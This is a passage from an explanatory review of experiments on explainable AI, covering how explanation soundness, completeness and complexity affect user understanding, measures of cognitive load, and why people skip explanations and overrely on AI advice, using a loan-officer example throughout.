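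Miller reports a later experiment by Tetlock and colleagues that fits the charitable reading. The dilution effect disappeared when participants knew that the facts had been selected at random. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, also found no dilution when they gave participants reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data, found weak support at best and proposed a motivational explanation instead. A reply, *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), disputes that criticism. The evidence for the effect is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it. *The Moral Dilution Effect* reports four studies with 2,535 participants in total, who judged both good and bad people less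 extremely when the descriptions included irrelevant details.

If a written rationale mentions that the applicant has two children, the officer may assume that this counted towards the prediction. A feature-weight chart that lists the children with a weight of zero rules out that assumption. On the conversational account, mentioning the children should therefore dilute the important reasons in the rationale but not in the chart. If Kemmelmeier is right, the zero may not prevent the dilution. None of these experiments used AI explanations, so they can't settle the dispute.

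### The music-recommender study

Miller discusses one experiment that tested AI explanations of different completeness and measured what people learned from them. For *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) built a system that recommended songs and explained its choices on paper. They describe explanations using two terms from formal logic, soundness and completeness. Soundness is how far each part of an explanation is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers ("the whole truth"). An explanation becomes less sound when it replaces the system's real reasoning with a simpler rule, and less complete when it leaves out some of that reasoning.

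Each participant named five artists, and the recommender searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 with the most similar tastes. It used those 15 users' listening to pick 20 more artists. Then 100 decision trees, each a short series of tests on features such as loudness and tempo, voted on which of the artists' popular songs the participant would like.

The 17 participants were 19 to 34 years old, and none had a background in computer science. Each received one of four versions of the explanation, all of which listed the song features available to the system.

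| Version | Participants | Reasons for each song | Similar listeners shown | System's certainty | Flow chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | 4 | Sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | 5 | One simplified tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | 4 | Sample of the real trees | 5 | No | No |
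| Low soundness, high completeness | 4 | A single feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Participants listened to up to eight recommended songs. After each one, a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it, and at the end they completed a questionnaire. Kulesza and colleagues counted each person's correct statements about the system, subtracted the incorrect ones and converted the result to a "mental-model score" from 0 to 10. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works.

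The researchers expected the fullest version to overload people and the medium version to be the best compromise. Instead, people with the fullest version got three of the four highest scores, and most people with the medium version scored near the bottom. Only people with the fullest version correctly described how the system selected songs. The complete but unsound version had the second-highest average. Nobody understood everything, and the best score was 8.4. At some point every participant thought the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had the complete list of features in front of them.

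Kulesza and colleagues estimated whether the explanations seemed worth the trouble by adding two ratings of benefit and subtracting NASA-TLX questionnaire ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration. The benefit ratings covered whether the time would be worthwhile if the recommendations improved, and whether the person would spend as long learning about another recommender. The complete but unsound version scored highest, the fullest version also did well, and the two less complete versions scored lowest. The researchers write that the fullest explanations achieved their results at "a surprisingly good cost/benefit ratio".

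Miller summarises the same study differently, writing that the sound and complete explanations gave the best mental models "but at the expense of cost/benefit". That is true only compared with the complete but unsound version. Compared with the other two, the fullest explanations did better on both mental models and cost/benefit. A reader who knows the study only from Miller's summary would conclude that people resented the effort of understanding, when they minded it surprisingly little. Miller also writes that the researchers trained the recommender to give less correct recommendations, but they simplified only the explanations and left the recommender unchanged.

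The "ratio" is weak evidence. It is a difference between two benefit ratings and three cost ratings, so its size depends partly on the number of questions of each kind. The benefit was also hypothetical, because it assumed that the recommendations would improve. Participants had set aside up to two hours for the study and had a researcher beside them asking about the explanations, whereas someone choosing a song at home or a loan officer with thirty files to finish might not read the flow chart.

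An oversimplified explanation can also be hard work if the reader has to puzzle over why it doesn't make sense. Kulesza and colleagues report that very low soundness increased mental demand, though they give no separate figures for it. One participant with the single-feature version could not understand why loudness kept coming up and nothing else did. Three of the four people with that version gave the lowest trust ratings in the study. They correctly suspected that the explanations were inaccurate, but they also doubted that the explanations covered everything important.

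The detailed versions also caused some strain. People who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others. People with high-soundness explanations consulted the flow chart about half as often as those with low-soundness ones, and the researchers suspect that the complicated sheet about each song drew attention away from it. But half of the high-soundness participants never received the flow chart, which could account for the whole difference. The cleanest comparisons are between versions that differ in only one quality. Adding completeness to a highly sound explanation raised scores from among the worst to among the best, and adding soundness to a highly complete one raised them less. With about four people in each group, one unusually attentive participant could have produced much of either result.

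The scores also measure how well people could describe the recommender, not whether they became better at spotting a bad recommendation. Of the three claims about simple explanations, the evidence supports the claim that people prefer fewer causes, in some kinds of problem. The small music study suggests that fuller explanations improve understanding. None of these experiments shows that simple explanations help people make better decisions, and in Lombrozo's the preference for simplicity led people to the less likely diagnosis.

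### "Be sound, be complete, don't overwhelm"

In 2015, Kulesza and colleagues turned their findings into three principles for explaining systems that users can correct: be sound, be complete, and don't overwhelm. Miller notes that the third conflicts with the first two. A perfectly sound and complete explanation of the music recommender would include all 100 trees for every song, but even the fullest version on paper showed only four.

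The principles don't define when an explanation becomes overwhelming, though for a reader who wants to catch mistakes, interpreting it should take no more effort than checking is worth. They also don't specify what to sacrifice first. The 2013 study recommends giving up soundness and keeping completeness if users don't find full explanations worth their attention. That may suit a music service, where the worst outcome is a song the listener finds dull, but it is poor advice for the loan officer, who could end up checking a reason the system never used.

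Leaving causes out of an explanation carries a different risk. Suppose the explanation for the van loan mentions only the missed payments, because they had the largest weight. The officer discovers that the missed payments were a clerical error and approves the loan. But the short period of self-employment had also added 15 percentage points to the predicted chance of default, and the officer never learned this. What the explanation said was true and easy to follow, but it made the missed payments look like the only reason for the prediction.

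Readers are unlikely to notice the gap if they already favour explanations with one cause. *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) reports that simple explanations are generally more probable before anyone looks at the evidence, but often fit the evidence less well. An AI system may draw on eleven entries because no single entry predicts default very well.

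Choosing a simple explanation may also distort what people remember of the evidence. In another of Lombrozo's experiments, 108 students watched slides of aliens testing positive or negative for each disease and later estimated how common the diseases were. The disease that caused both symptoms affected about 7% of the aliens. In a version where the two-disease explanation was twice as likely as the single-disease one, students who chose two diseases estimated this figure at 8% on average, while those who chose the single disease estimated it at 19%. The single-disease group did not overestimate the other diseases, so poor memory in general doesn't explain the error. Lombrozo concludes that they probably chose the simple explanation and then inflated the disease's frequency to match.

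This makes one of Miller's suggestions risky for decision support. Miller writes that if the goal is to build trust, a system might rank simplicity, generality and agreement with what people already believe "beside or even above likelihood" when it selects an explanation. People may well trust such explanations more. But an officer who already suspects that self-employed applicants are unreliable would then most often see explanations that confirm the suspicion, whether or not self-employment was the main reason for the prediction. In Miller's 2023 proposal for decision support, the system offers evidence for and against the possible decisions instead of justifying one recommendation.

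## What makes an explanation hard to follow

Lombrozo counted causes, and Kulesza and colleagues compared whole explanations, so neither study could show which features make an explanation hard to follow. The van loan makes these features easier to separate, because the same rejection can be explained in two ways that require different work from the reader. One explanation is the rule from earlier, "if at least two missed payments and under two years of self-employment, then reject". The other is a scorecard with ten weights, such as 12.5 points for each missed payment. The officer multiplies each weight by the applicant's corresponding figure and adds up the results.

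| Source of effort | Two-condition rule | Ten weights |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Two conditions | Ten weights and ten figures |
| New concepts | None, unless the rule uses a term such as "thin file" that the officer must look up | None |
| Repeated terms | "Missed payments" may appear in several rules | Each entry appears once |
| Curves and interactions | "And" makes one condition depend on the other | None, because a weight adds the same amount per unit in every case |
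| Applying it to the case | Compare two figures with two thresholds | Ten multiplications and nine additions |

Developers usually control an explanation's complexity by limiting the number of items in it, because that is the easiest thing to measure. Experiments suggest that other factors often add more effort.

### Length, new concepts and repeated terms

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied three of these sources separately in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote sets of rules by hand for a fictional system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so participants couldn't draw on what they already knew. A typical rule recommended dairy or vegetables for an alien in certain moods or weather. Participants saw three facts about an alien, then chose a recommendation that fitted the rules, judged whether a given recommendation fitted, or judged whether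 the answer would change if one fact changed.

In these experiments, a new concept was a combination of facts that the rules treated as a unit. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the study, used "windy" for any alien that was checking the news or coughing. A bank might similarly define "thin file" as under two years of self-employment or fewer than three credit accounts. The officer has to work out whether the term applies before using any rule that contains it.

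The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed data from 367, excluding the others mainly for failing the practice questions. The table gives the estimated extra time for a correct answer.

| Change to the explanation | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
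| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out in each rule | 7.9 seconds | 13.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of a term | 0.9 seconds (may be chance) | 1.9 seconds (may be chance) |

The evidence on length is a little inconsistent. In the paper's text, the effect of length is statistically significant only for meals, but the published figures show stronger evidence for medicines. The effect of new concepts was clear for both meals and medicines. In the maze example, where a check was worth at most 25 seconds, four new concepts would take nearly all of that time.

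However, the comparison between lines and concepts is uneven, because participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skim past lines that didn't fit the alien. Reading therefore took six seconds longer for each concept the reader had to use, and one second longer for each line the reader could mostly ignore.

Naming concepts slowed participants down, which surprised the researchers, who had expected names to save time. The extra line for each definition may explain part of the delay, but at about a second per line it accounts for only a few of the extra seconds. Lage and colleagues suggest that a name forces the reader to look in two places, the definition and the rule, instead of working everything out from one long line. The result may not apply to an officer who has used the term "thin file" for years, because the definitions in the study were unfamiliar to participants.

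None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so any difficulty probably made them slower rather than less accurate. When the researchers imposed time limits in pilot tests, accuracy fell sharply. An officer with thirty files to finish may therefore make mistakes with an explanation that only slowed down the participants in the main experiments.

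The task mattered as much as the rules. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a changed fact would change the answer than to choose a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. All three tasks tested whether people could apply the rules, not whether they could tell that the system was wrong.

### Curves in charts

A generalised additive model uses a separate curve for each feature and adds up the values from those curves. It can therefore show that the first two years of self-employment matter more than the next ten, which a single weight can't. The officer would see one small graph per entry, and the graph for self-employment might fall steeply and then level off.

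Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, proposed measuring the difficulty of such charts in "visual chunks", the sections of a curve between its turning points. A curve with three turning points has four chunks. Their estimate of cognitive load for a whole display is proportional to:

C + αL + βB

C is the total number of chunks in the curved graphs, L is the number of straight-line graphs, and B is the number of bars, which show simple weights. The constants α and β convert lines and bars into equivalent numbers of chunks. The COGAM software searches for simpler versions of a model by smoothing curves, straightening them or dropping features, and a designer chooses among the results.

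Simplifying the display means simplifying the model behind it, which can make the model's predictions less accurate. The researchers measured this trade-off on four datasets: house prices in two places, the strength of concrete and the quality of wine. On two of them, some simplified models were about as accurate as the full set of curves but put about as little mental load on the reader as a plain bar chart. On another, accuracy fell steadily as the load fell. On the fourth, plain weights were slightly more accurate than the curves.

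To set the constants, Abdul and colleagues timed 305 people as each studied one of 27 displays about house prices, knowing they would have to reproduce it from memory. Reading time rose with the number of curved graphs. But with the number of graphs held constant, more chunks were associated with slightly shorter times, the opposite of the assumption behind the measure. The number of chunks rose in nearly fixed proportion to the number of curved graphs, so the experiment couldn't separate their effects.

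A later study did so by showing people one graph at a time. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, had 57 people rate the mental effort of graphs from 1 to 9, using 144 graphs in all. The number of turning points explained 86.4% of the variation in the graphs' average ratings, and visual chunks explained 85.7%. The fitted formula was:

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + turning points)

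The first turning point adds almost 1 point to the rating, while the twelfth adds about 0.1. This supports the idea behind chunks but not the assumption that each one adds the same amount. It also suggests that slightly smoothing a very jagged curve would help little.

The 86.4% figure overstates how well the formula would predict one person's effort, because it describes averages over at least twelve people. Kruschel and colleagues also removed the labels from the graphs, so participants didn't have to relate a curve to a house or a borrower. In a preliminary analysis, however, more people misread values from the graphs with higher predicted effort.

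Neither measure covers interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Two missed payments might be alarming for a fourteen-month-old business but unimportant for a fourteen-year-old one. Separate curves can't show this because each shows the effect of one feature on its own. Some models add a coloured map for a pair of features, but Abdul and colleagues point out that the mental load of reading areas and shades would need its own measure.

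### Applying the explanation to the case

In the main COGAM experiment, 398 people saw house-price predictions explained by a bar chart of weights, a full set of curves or a mixture of the two. All had passed a chart-reading test that most applicants failed. They read the bar chart and the mixture about equally quickly, but took longer to read the full curves and remembered them less well.

The order reversed when people had to use the charts. With the chart in view, they estimated how much the price would change if one factor rose or fell by a given amount. Those with the full curves were the most accurate, and those with the bar chart were the least. A person can read two heights off a curve and subtract, but has to multiply a weight by the change and remember that a negative weight reverses the direction. One participant complained that the multipliers "relied on me doing a large portion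 of the math".

Recent studies model this work step by step. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) simulated a reader who chooses among ways of reasoning by weighing each one's chance of being right against the time it takes. The simulated reader takes one second to find and read an item and two seconds to do a mental calculation. These times are assumptions based on earlier research, but they give a rough estimate of how long each of the two loan explanations takes to follow.

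Working through all ten weights would take 58 seconds: 20 for reading, 20 for multiplication and 18 for addition. The two-condition rule takes four readings and two comparisons, or about eight seconds if a comparison takes as long as a calculation. A chart that had already multiplied each weight by the applicant's figure would still show ten items but would take about half the effort, with ten readings and nine additions, or 28 seconds. These totals leave out the time the model adds for settling on a decision.

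In practice, people take shortcuts. The researchers listened to 24 students reason aloud about wines and mushrooms. Some multiplied the weights approximately and ignored small contributions. Others skipped the multiplication and judged each entry by its direction and whether its value looked high or low. In a later analysis of 27,600 trials from 340 participants, approximate calculation did worse than this rougher method when the values were large.

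In the larger study, weights helped more with wine, where the features had roughly linear effects, and rules helped more with mushrooms, where they didn't. The study did not show that either is easier in general. Effort may not fully explain these results, because both explanations were simplified models fitted to imitate the AI, and a weighted sum imitates abrupt thresholds poorly even if it is easy to read.

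Rules were also harder to use from memory. To recall a decision tree, a person must remember the first test and its threshold, then which test follows, and one mistake can lead them down the wrong branch. Weights are separate facts, so a person who forgets one can still use the others. Ease of recall matters more to a trainee learning how the system works than to an officer who can see the rule on the screen.

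Leaving information out can also make an explanation take more effort to follow. In *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 20 students predicted an AI's decisions from five features and a chart. When the bars showed whether each feature counted for or against the decision, all the participants who saw them compared the largest bars on each side and considered the smaller ones only if the result was close.

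When the bars showed only how important each feature was, there was less information on the screen but people had to infer more, because they had to work out the direction of each feature's effect themselves. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values for the important features. Some guessed the direction of each bar and added them up. Others looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the feature values, which is unreliable because a feature's importance depends on its value.

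Rawshan and colleagues turned these methods into simulated readers that store past cases and retrieve similar, recent ones. The simulations matched the decisions of a larger group of participants better than standard machine-learning models did. They support the view that people read charts selectively, even with only five features. An officer shown ten weights may spend far less than 58 seconds on them, but will then miss some of the information in the chart.

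### Understanding against workload

If more detail improves understanding but takes more work, a designer needs a way to decide how much to include. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, borrowed one from information theory. Their method groups similar cases together and chooses the grouping that maximises:

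I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

X is the full description of a case, Y is the quantity the reader wants to understand, and Z is the simplified description in the explanation. Informativeness, I(Y;Z), is the number of bits Z gives about Y, and complexity, I(X;Z), is the number it gives about X. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. The constant β, unrelated to the β in COGAM, sets how much informativeness a designer will give up to remove one bit of complexity.

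Suppose a bank has eight equally common types of applicant, and its system assigns two types to each of four risk levels. An explanation could describe all eight types, only the four risk levels, or only whether an applicant is in the high-risk or low-risk half.

| Groups in the explanation | Informativeness | Complexity | Score when β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight types | 2 bits | 3 bits | 0.5 |
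| Four risk levels | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.0 |
| Two halves | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| One group | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

Describing all eight types takes one more bit of information than necessary, because the system treats the two types at each level alike. Four groups give the best score here. If β is above 1, putting everyone in one group scores best, which amounts to giving no explanation.

Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities match what people experience. In one experiment, 51 people saw a map of a five-by-five grid, divided into at most eight regions according to the reward for visiting each square. They then ranked features of the reward by importance, drew the route they thought would earn the most, and filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire.

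The researchers measured distortion instead of informativeness. Distortion is the average squared error in predicting a square's reward from its region. Some maps grouped squares by row or column regardless of reward, which raised distortion without changing complexity. When rewards were scattered at random, distortion correlated with the quality of people's routes at −0.68, and complexity correlated with workload at 0.53. When rewards declined smoothly from one square, these correlations were −0.63 and 0.23, and the 0.23 could have been due to chance.

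A similar experiment with 47 people used colours instead of squares. Complexity correlated only weakly with workload, at 0.24 and 0.18 in the two versions, although the link was statistically significant when the researchers pooled the data. Distortion no longer reliably predicted the quality of people's routes. The researchers suggest that lucky guesses may have obscured the effect. They also point out that people had to read each colour's value on one chart and apply it to a separate grid, whereas the first experiment put the explanation on the grid itself.

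The formula doesn't account for that extra step, because moving a chart to another window changes neither I(Y;Z) nor I(X;Z). It also gives an expert and a novice the same complexity score. Counting bits is therefore more useful for removing distinctions that the system doesn't use than for predicting how tired a reader will be. The exact method is also hard to apply to large problems, because listing every possible combination of eleven loan entries is much harder than listing 25 squares.

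### Whether knowledge matters more than length

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) argues that the size of an algorithm matters much less than whether it matches an idea people already have. The paper proposes that this idea must be available (it comes to mind easily), compact (a person can treat it as a single concept) and aligned (the person and the algorithm apply it in the same way).

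They tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Each person studied a feed ranked by one algorithm, practised with feedback and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. People were right 85% of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions. When it failed at least one, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

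Computational simplicity by itself didn't make an algorithm much easier to predict. A neural network that ranked posts by severe toxicity was among the predictable algorithms, while a simple count of commas relative to other punctuation left people close to guessing. The hard part was mostly working out what the algorithm did. People who described it completely correctly then got 97.5% of their predictions right.

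This suggests that a very short explanation could help when an algorithm is unfamiliar but simple. "It ranks posts by their share of commas" would probably have been enough. One sentence would help less with an algorithm that combines several unrelated measures, because the reader would still have to keep them all in mind. The experiment didn't test either case, since participants saw ranked posts without explanations.

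The gap between 85% and 54% also depends on how the researchers built and classified the algorithms. They made some algorithms unaligned by adding random noise, which limits how well anyone could predict them. Some correct predictions also came from wrong ideas. In the feed ranked by likes, for example, a person who believed that views decided the order would have predicted correctly every time.

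What people already know affects which ideas they can take in as a single unit. Popowski and colleagues cite research on chess in which experts could reconstruct a briefly seen board better than novices because they remembered configurations instead of individual pieces. An experienced loan officer has the same advantage over a trainee when reading an applicant's file.

Some readers lack the knowledge to use the format. Only 21% of those who attempted Abdul and colleagues' main study passed the screening, and Kruschel and colleagues excluded 26 of 83 people for missing at least one of five questions about line graphs. Lage and colleagues lost more than half of their recruits, though many of those were rushing to get paid. The estimates of seconds per line and effort per turning point therefore describe people who could already read the material, and removing two turning points won't help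 someone much if they can't read a line graph.

A reader's knowledge probably matters more than the explanation's length, because it determines how many separate items the explanation contains for that reader. Length still matters for the same reader, as the extra second per line shows. None of these experiments tested the comparison directly by giving short and long explanations to both novices and experts.

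Familiarity can make mistakes harder to catch. Popowski and colleagues note that people often need to know more about how an algorithm works to detect its errors than to predict its usual behaviour. If the system identifies risky applicants the same way the officer does, the officer will follow its explanation easily but may also make the same mistakes.

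## Why people skip explanations

In most of the experiments on difficulty, people could do the task only by using the explanation. A loan officer can skip the explanation, read "55%, reject" and open the next file. When experiments let people ignore an explanation, many people read very little of it.

### How much people read

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to study trust and were surprised by how little time participants spent on the explanations. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice from a table of data about each student, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Three of the four groups also saw how much each entry in the table had counted towards the suggestion, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a written description.

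For one student, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation that told participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the people shown this instruction, 87% didn't follow it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The 87% figure probably overstates how many people ignored the explanation. The instruction appeared with the easiest student in the set, where the AI agreed with what everyone had already chosen, and the figure also includes anyone who read the instruction but refused to give a wrong answer.

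People spent only about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them, which may be sensible. Participants were right 65.5% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the AI would be wrong about 16% of the time when the two agreed and 41% of the time when they disagreed. An explanation is therefore much more likely to expose a mistake when they disagree.

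Reading more didn't obviously help, either. People who took over 20 seconds to make the final choice were right less often than people who took under two, probably because they spent longer on students who were harder to judge. Overall, 72.3% of final choices were correct, compared with the 73% someone would have scored by accepting every suggestion without reading anything.

Doctors in a simulated intensive care unit also made little use of explanations to catch errors. According to *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, they looked more at unsafe AI recommendations than at safe ones, but paid no more attention to the explanations when the recommendation was unsafe. They stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but did not stop all the unsafe ones. They may have been comparing the advice with the patient in front of them, which they could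 do without the explanation.

Short explanations on a small screen are harder to ignore. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of language-model recommendations on very small devices, people took longer to choose a recommendation when it came with an explanation. Unstructured explanations added more than twice as much time as structured ones that were always on screen. The structured explanations also raised acceptance by about seven percentage points, while the unstructured ones barely changed it.

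### Habit or calculation

There are two main accounts of why people accept AI answers without checking them. The first is that they do so out of habit and bias. People who see a prediction shift their own judgement towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. They then accept the prediction through fast, automatic thinking and never start the slow, effortful thinking that might have found a mistake. An explanation can make this worse, because people may take its mere presence as a reason to trust the system. Expertise gives little protection against these biases. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue against this account, cite surveys that attribute about 75% of doctors' diagnostic errors to cognitive factors.

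Experiments that change only the order of the information support this account. In one reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw a number and some background information, then made an estimate. Their estimates were, on average, 68% of the way from that number to the true value when the number came after the background, but only 51% when it came before. Both groups had the same material to read, so a wish to save effort doesn't explain the difference, unless seeing the number early made people read the rest less carefully. The numbers were not AI advice, but a loan officer whose system shows "55%" above the applicant's file also sees the number first.

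Evidence from AI advice is harder to interpret. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates alone and then again with an AI's recommendation. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it, their average was 0.51. That may be anchoring, but moving halfway toward a second opinion is often the best response. Under time pressure, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Stronger anchoring could explain that shift, but so could experts saving effort because they had less time.

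Vasconcelos and colleagues defend the other account, that people weigh effort against reward, possibly without realizing it, and skip explanations that aren't worth the effort of reading. Acceptance isn't a fixed habit, since people seldom send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss, and they overrule a voice assistant that has misheard them.

Both accounts predict that people will accept wrong answers and leave explanations unread, so this behaviour doesn't favour either account. They differ on what would change it. If effort is the cause, overreliance should fall when explanations are easier to follow or right answers are more valuable.

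### Five maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this prediction in their maze experiments, which had 731 participants and an AI that was right 80% of the time.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Maze size, with or without a highlighted route | 340 | Highlights reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, with no clear effect in small or medium ones |
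| Highlighted or written route | 340, including 170 from the maze-size experiment | Less overreliance with highlights than with writing |
| How obvious the AI's mistakes were | 286, including 255 from the experiments above | No overreliance at all with the most obvious display |
| Bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 for a right answer | 114 | Less overreliance at $0.50 |
| Pay offered for solving a maze with an explanation | 76 | People gave up more pay for explanations in medium mazes than in small ones, and for highlights than for writing |

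The first three experiments all use results from the same 85 people for highlighted routes in the largest mazes. If those people were unusually careful, highlights would look effective in all three experiments. The bonus experiment is a better replication because it used new participants and again found that highlights reduced overreliance in the largest mazes.

The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. When people saw only the AI's prediction, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones, as the effort account predicts. The estimated benefit of a highlighted route also grew with maze size, measured in the units of the researchers' statistical model rather than in percentage points.

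| Maze | Reduction in overreliance with highlights | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Large | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted a reduction in medium mazes but didn't find one. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough for the explanation to save much effort. The interval is mostly above zero, so a modest benefit is still possible. A figure caption in an earlier version of the study, *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), reports a reduction for medium mazes, but the estimate in that paper is the same as the later one and doesn't support the caption.

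The experiment shows that highlights helped in large mazes, but it can't rule out a similar benefit in small ones. The researchers count their prediction of no difference in small mazes as confirmed, but the interval for that result is the widest of the three and includes the benefit they found in large mazes. They had also kept only small mazes that all six of their testers solved unaided, which left little overreliance for an explanation to remove.

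Written routes led to more overreliance than highlights in both medium and large mazes, but no more or less than showing no explanation. People who found the written routes too tedious to trace seem to have decided as they would have with the prediction alone.

This weakens the case that the mere presence of an explanation makes people trust a system, since a list of forty directions looks at least as impressive as a coloured line. However, the comparison was exploratory, and the evidence is less clear for medium mazes. The combined published estimates for those mazes suggest slightly more overreliance with written routes than with none, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also didn't include reading time among their main measures, although anyone who traced half a route and then gave up lost some time without benefit.

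To find out whether some overreliance would always remain, the researchers made the AI's mistakes very easy to see. When the predicted route went through a wall, one display stopped drawing it at the wall and another drew the part beyond the wall in blue. None of the 15 people who saw the blue version accepted a wrong answer. But if one person in ten would sometimes accept such an answer, a group that small would include none of them about a fifth of the time. The display that stopped at the wall, which 16 people saw, did better than no explanation but not reliably better than ordinary highlights.

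In the bonus experiment, each person solved large mazes at both bonus rates and accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher one, as the formula for the checking benefit implies. The comparison combines people who had highlighted routes with people who had only predictions, so it shows that money made people check more carefully, but not that it made them read explanations they would otherwise have skipped.

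In the payment experiment, people gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one. The researchers made each credit worth half as much in small mazes, which should have led people to spend more of them there, so the real difference may be larger. People were willing to pay for highlights in medium mazes even though the first experiment found no clear reduction in overreliance there. One explanation is that the highlights mostly saved them work they would otherwise have done themselves.

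### Routes through walls

In the maze experiments, the AI's route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong, so anyone who followed the route carefully would find the mistake. Few real explanations have this advantage. Participants had also practised with the AI beforehand and learned after each maze whether their answer was correct, so they had a chance to discover that a route through a wall meant the AI was wrong.

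A loan officer can read every bar in a chart of feature weights and still have no reason to object to a wrong rejection, because nothing in the loan file makes the error obvious. According to the effort account, people should skip even an explanation that takes two seconds to read if they gain nothing from reading it.

The experiments varied how easy the explanations were to follow but not how reliably they exposed mistakes. They support the claim that making an explanation easier to follow reduces overreliance when it reliably exposes mistakes, which is narrower than the title of the 2023 paper might suggest. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they chose "perfect" explanations and that real systems don't provide them. They expect poorer explanations to increase overreliance but didn't test this.

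The blue display is even further from anything a real system could offer. To change the colour at the right point, the software has to detect that the route has gone through a wall, and software that could detect this could have chosen another exit. The result shows that people reject an answer when they can plainly see it is wrong, which rules out an unbreakable habit of acceptance. But a lending system can't mark its own mistakes for users in this way.

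### Paying people to think

Experiments without explanations also show that people respond to rewards. In Holstein and colleagues' photograph experiment, people accepted the AI's label in 50.5% of cases when a right answer paid the same whether they accepted the label or solved the image themselves. With a bonus for solving any image correctly, acceptance fell to 13.0%. With a bonus only on images where the AI was unsure, it fell to 19.9%. These participants accepted the label on 45.2% of images without a bonus but only 10.1% of images with one, a difference that a fixed habit of accepting labels wouldn't explain.

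Some of that apparent effort wasn't real, because people could choose to "solve" an image and then enter the label the AI had just suggested. They did this far more often when every image carried a bonus. On images where the AI was better than they were, the bonuses also made people less likely to accept its label. Acceptance fell from 73.4% to 29.7% with the general bonus and to 52.3% with the selective one. People responded to the reward without always considering whether they or the AI were more likely to be right.

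Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, put more weight on the tendency to accept. They call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", which they distinguish from using a calculator to do a sum. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions and could ask a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after it had given them wrong answers.

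In the third experiment of a study covered in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, researchers offered some participants 20 cents for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. The share of faulty advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%, but they still followed more than half of it.

The twenty-cent bonus may be too small to make checking worthwhile. Someone who believes the chatbot is right 80% of the time can expect to gain at most four cents by checking an answer, which is what the maze participants earned in 12 seconds. Many reasoning puzzles take longer than that. But the feedback should soon have shown people that the chatbot was less reliable than they thought, so this calculation doesn't fully explain why they still accepted its answers. The experiment introduced the bonus and the feedback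 together, so it can't show whether people needed a reason to think or just needed to learn that the chatbot made mistakes.

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the effort account. The study asked 52 people to diagnose a fictional bone disease in X-rays of blocky creatures. For one group, the disease was mild and the promised bonus was £1.50. For the other, it was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50, with a stricter accuracy requirement. The AI correctly diagnosed 28 of the 40 X-rays. If the bonuses shrank evenly as accuracy fell, accepting every suggestion would have earned about two-thirds of the small bonus and none of the large one.

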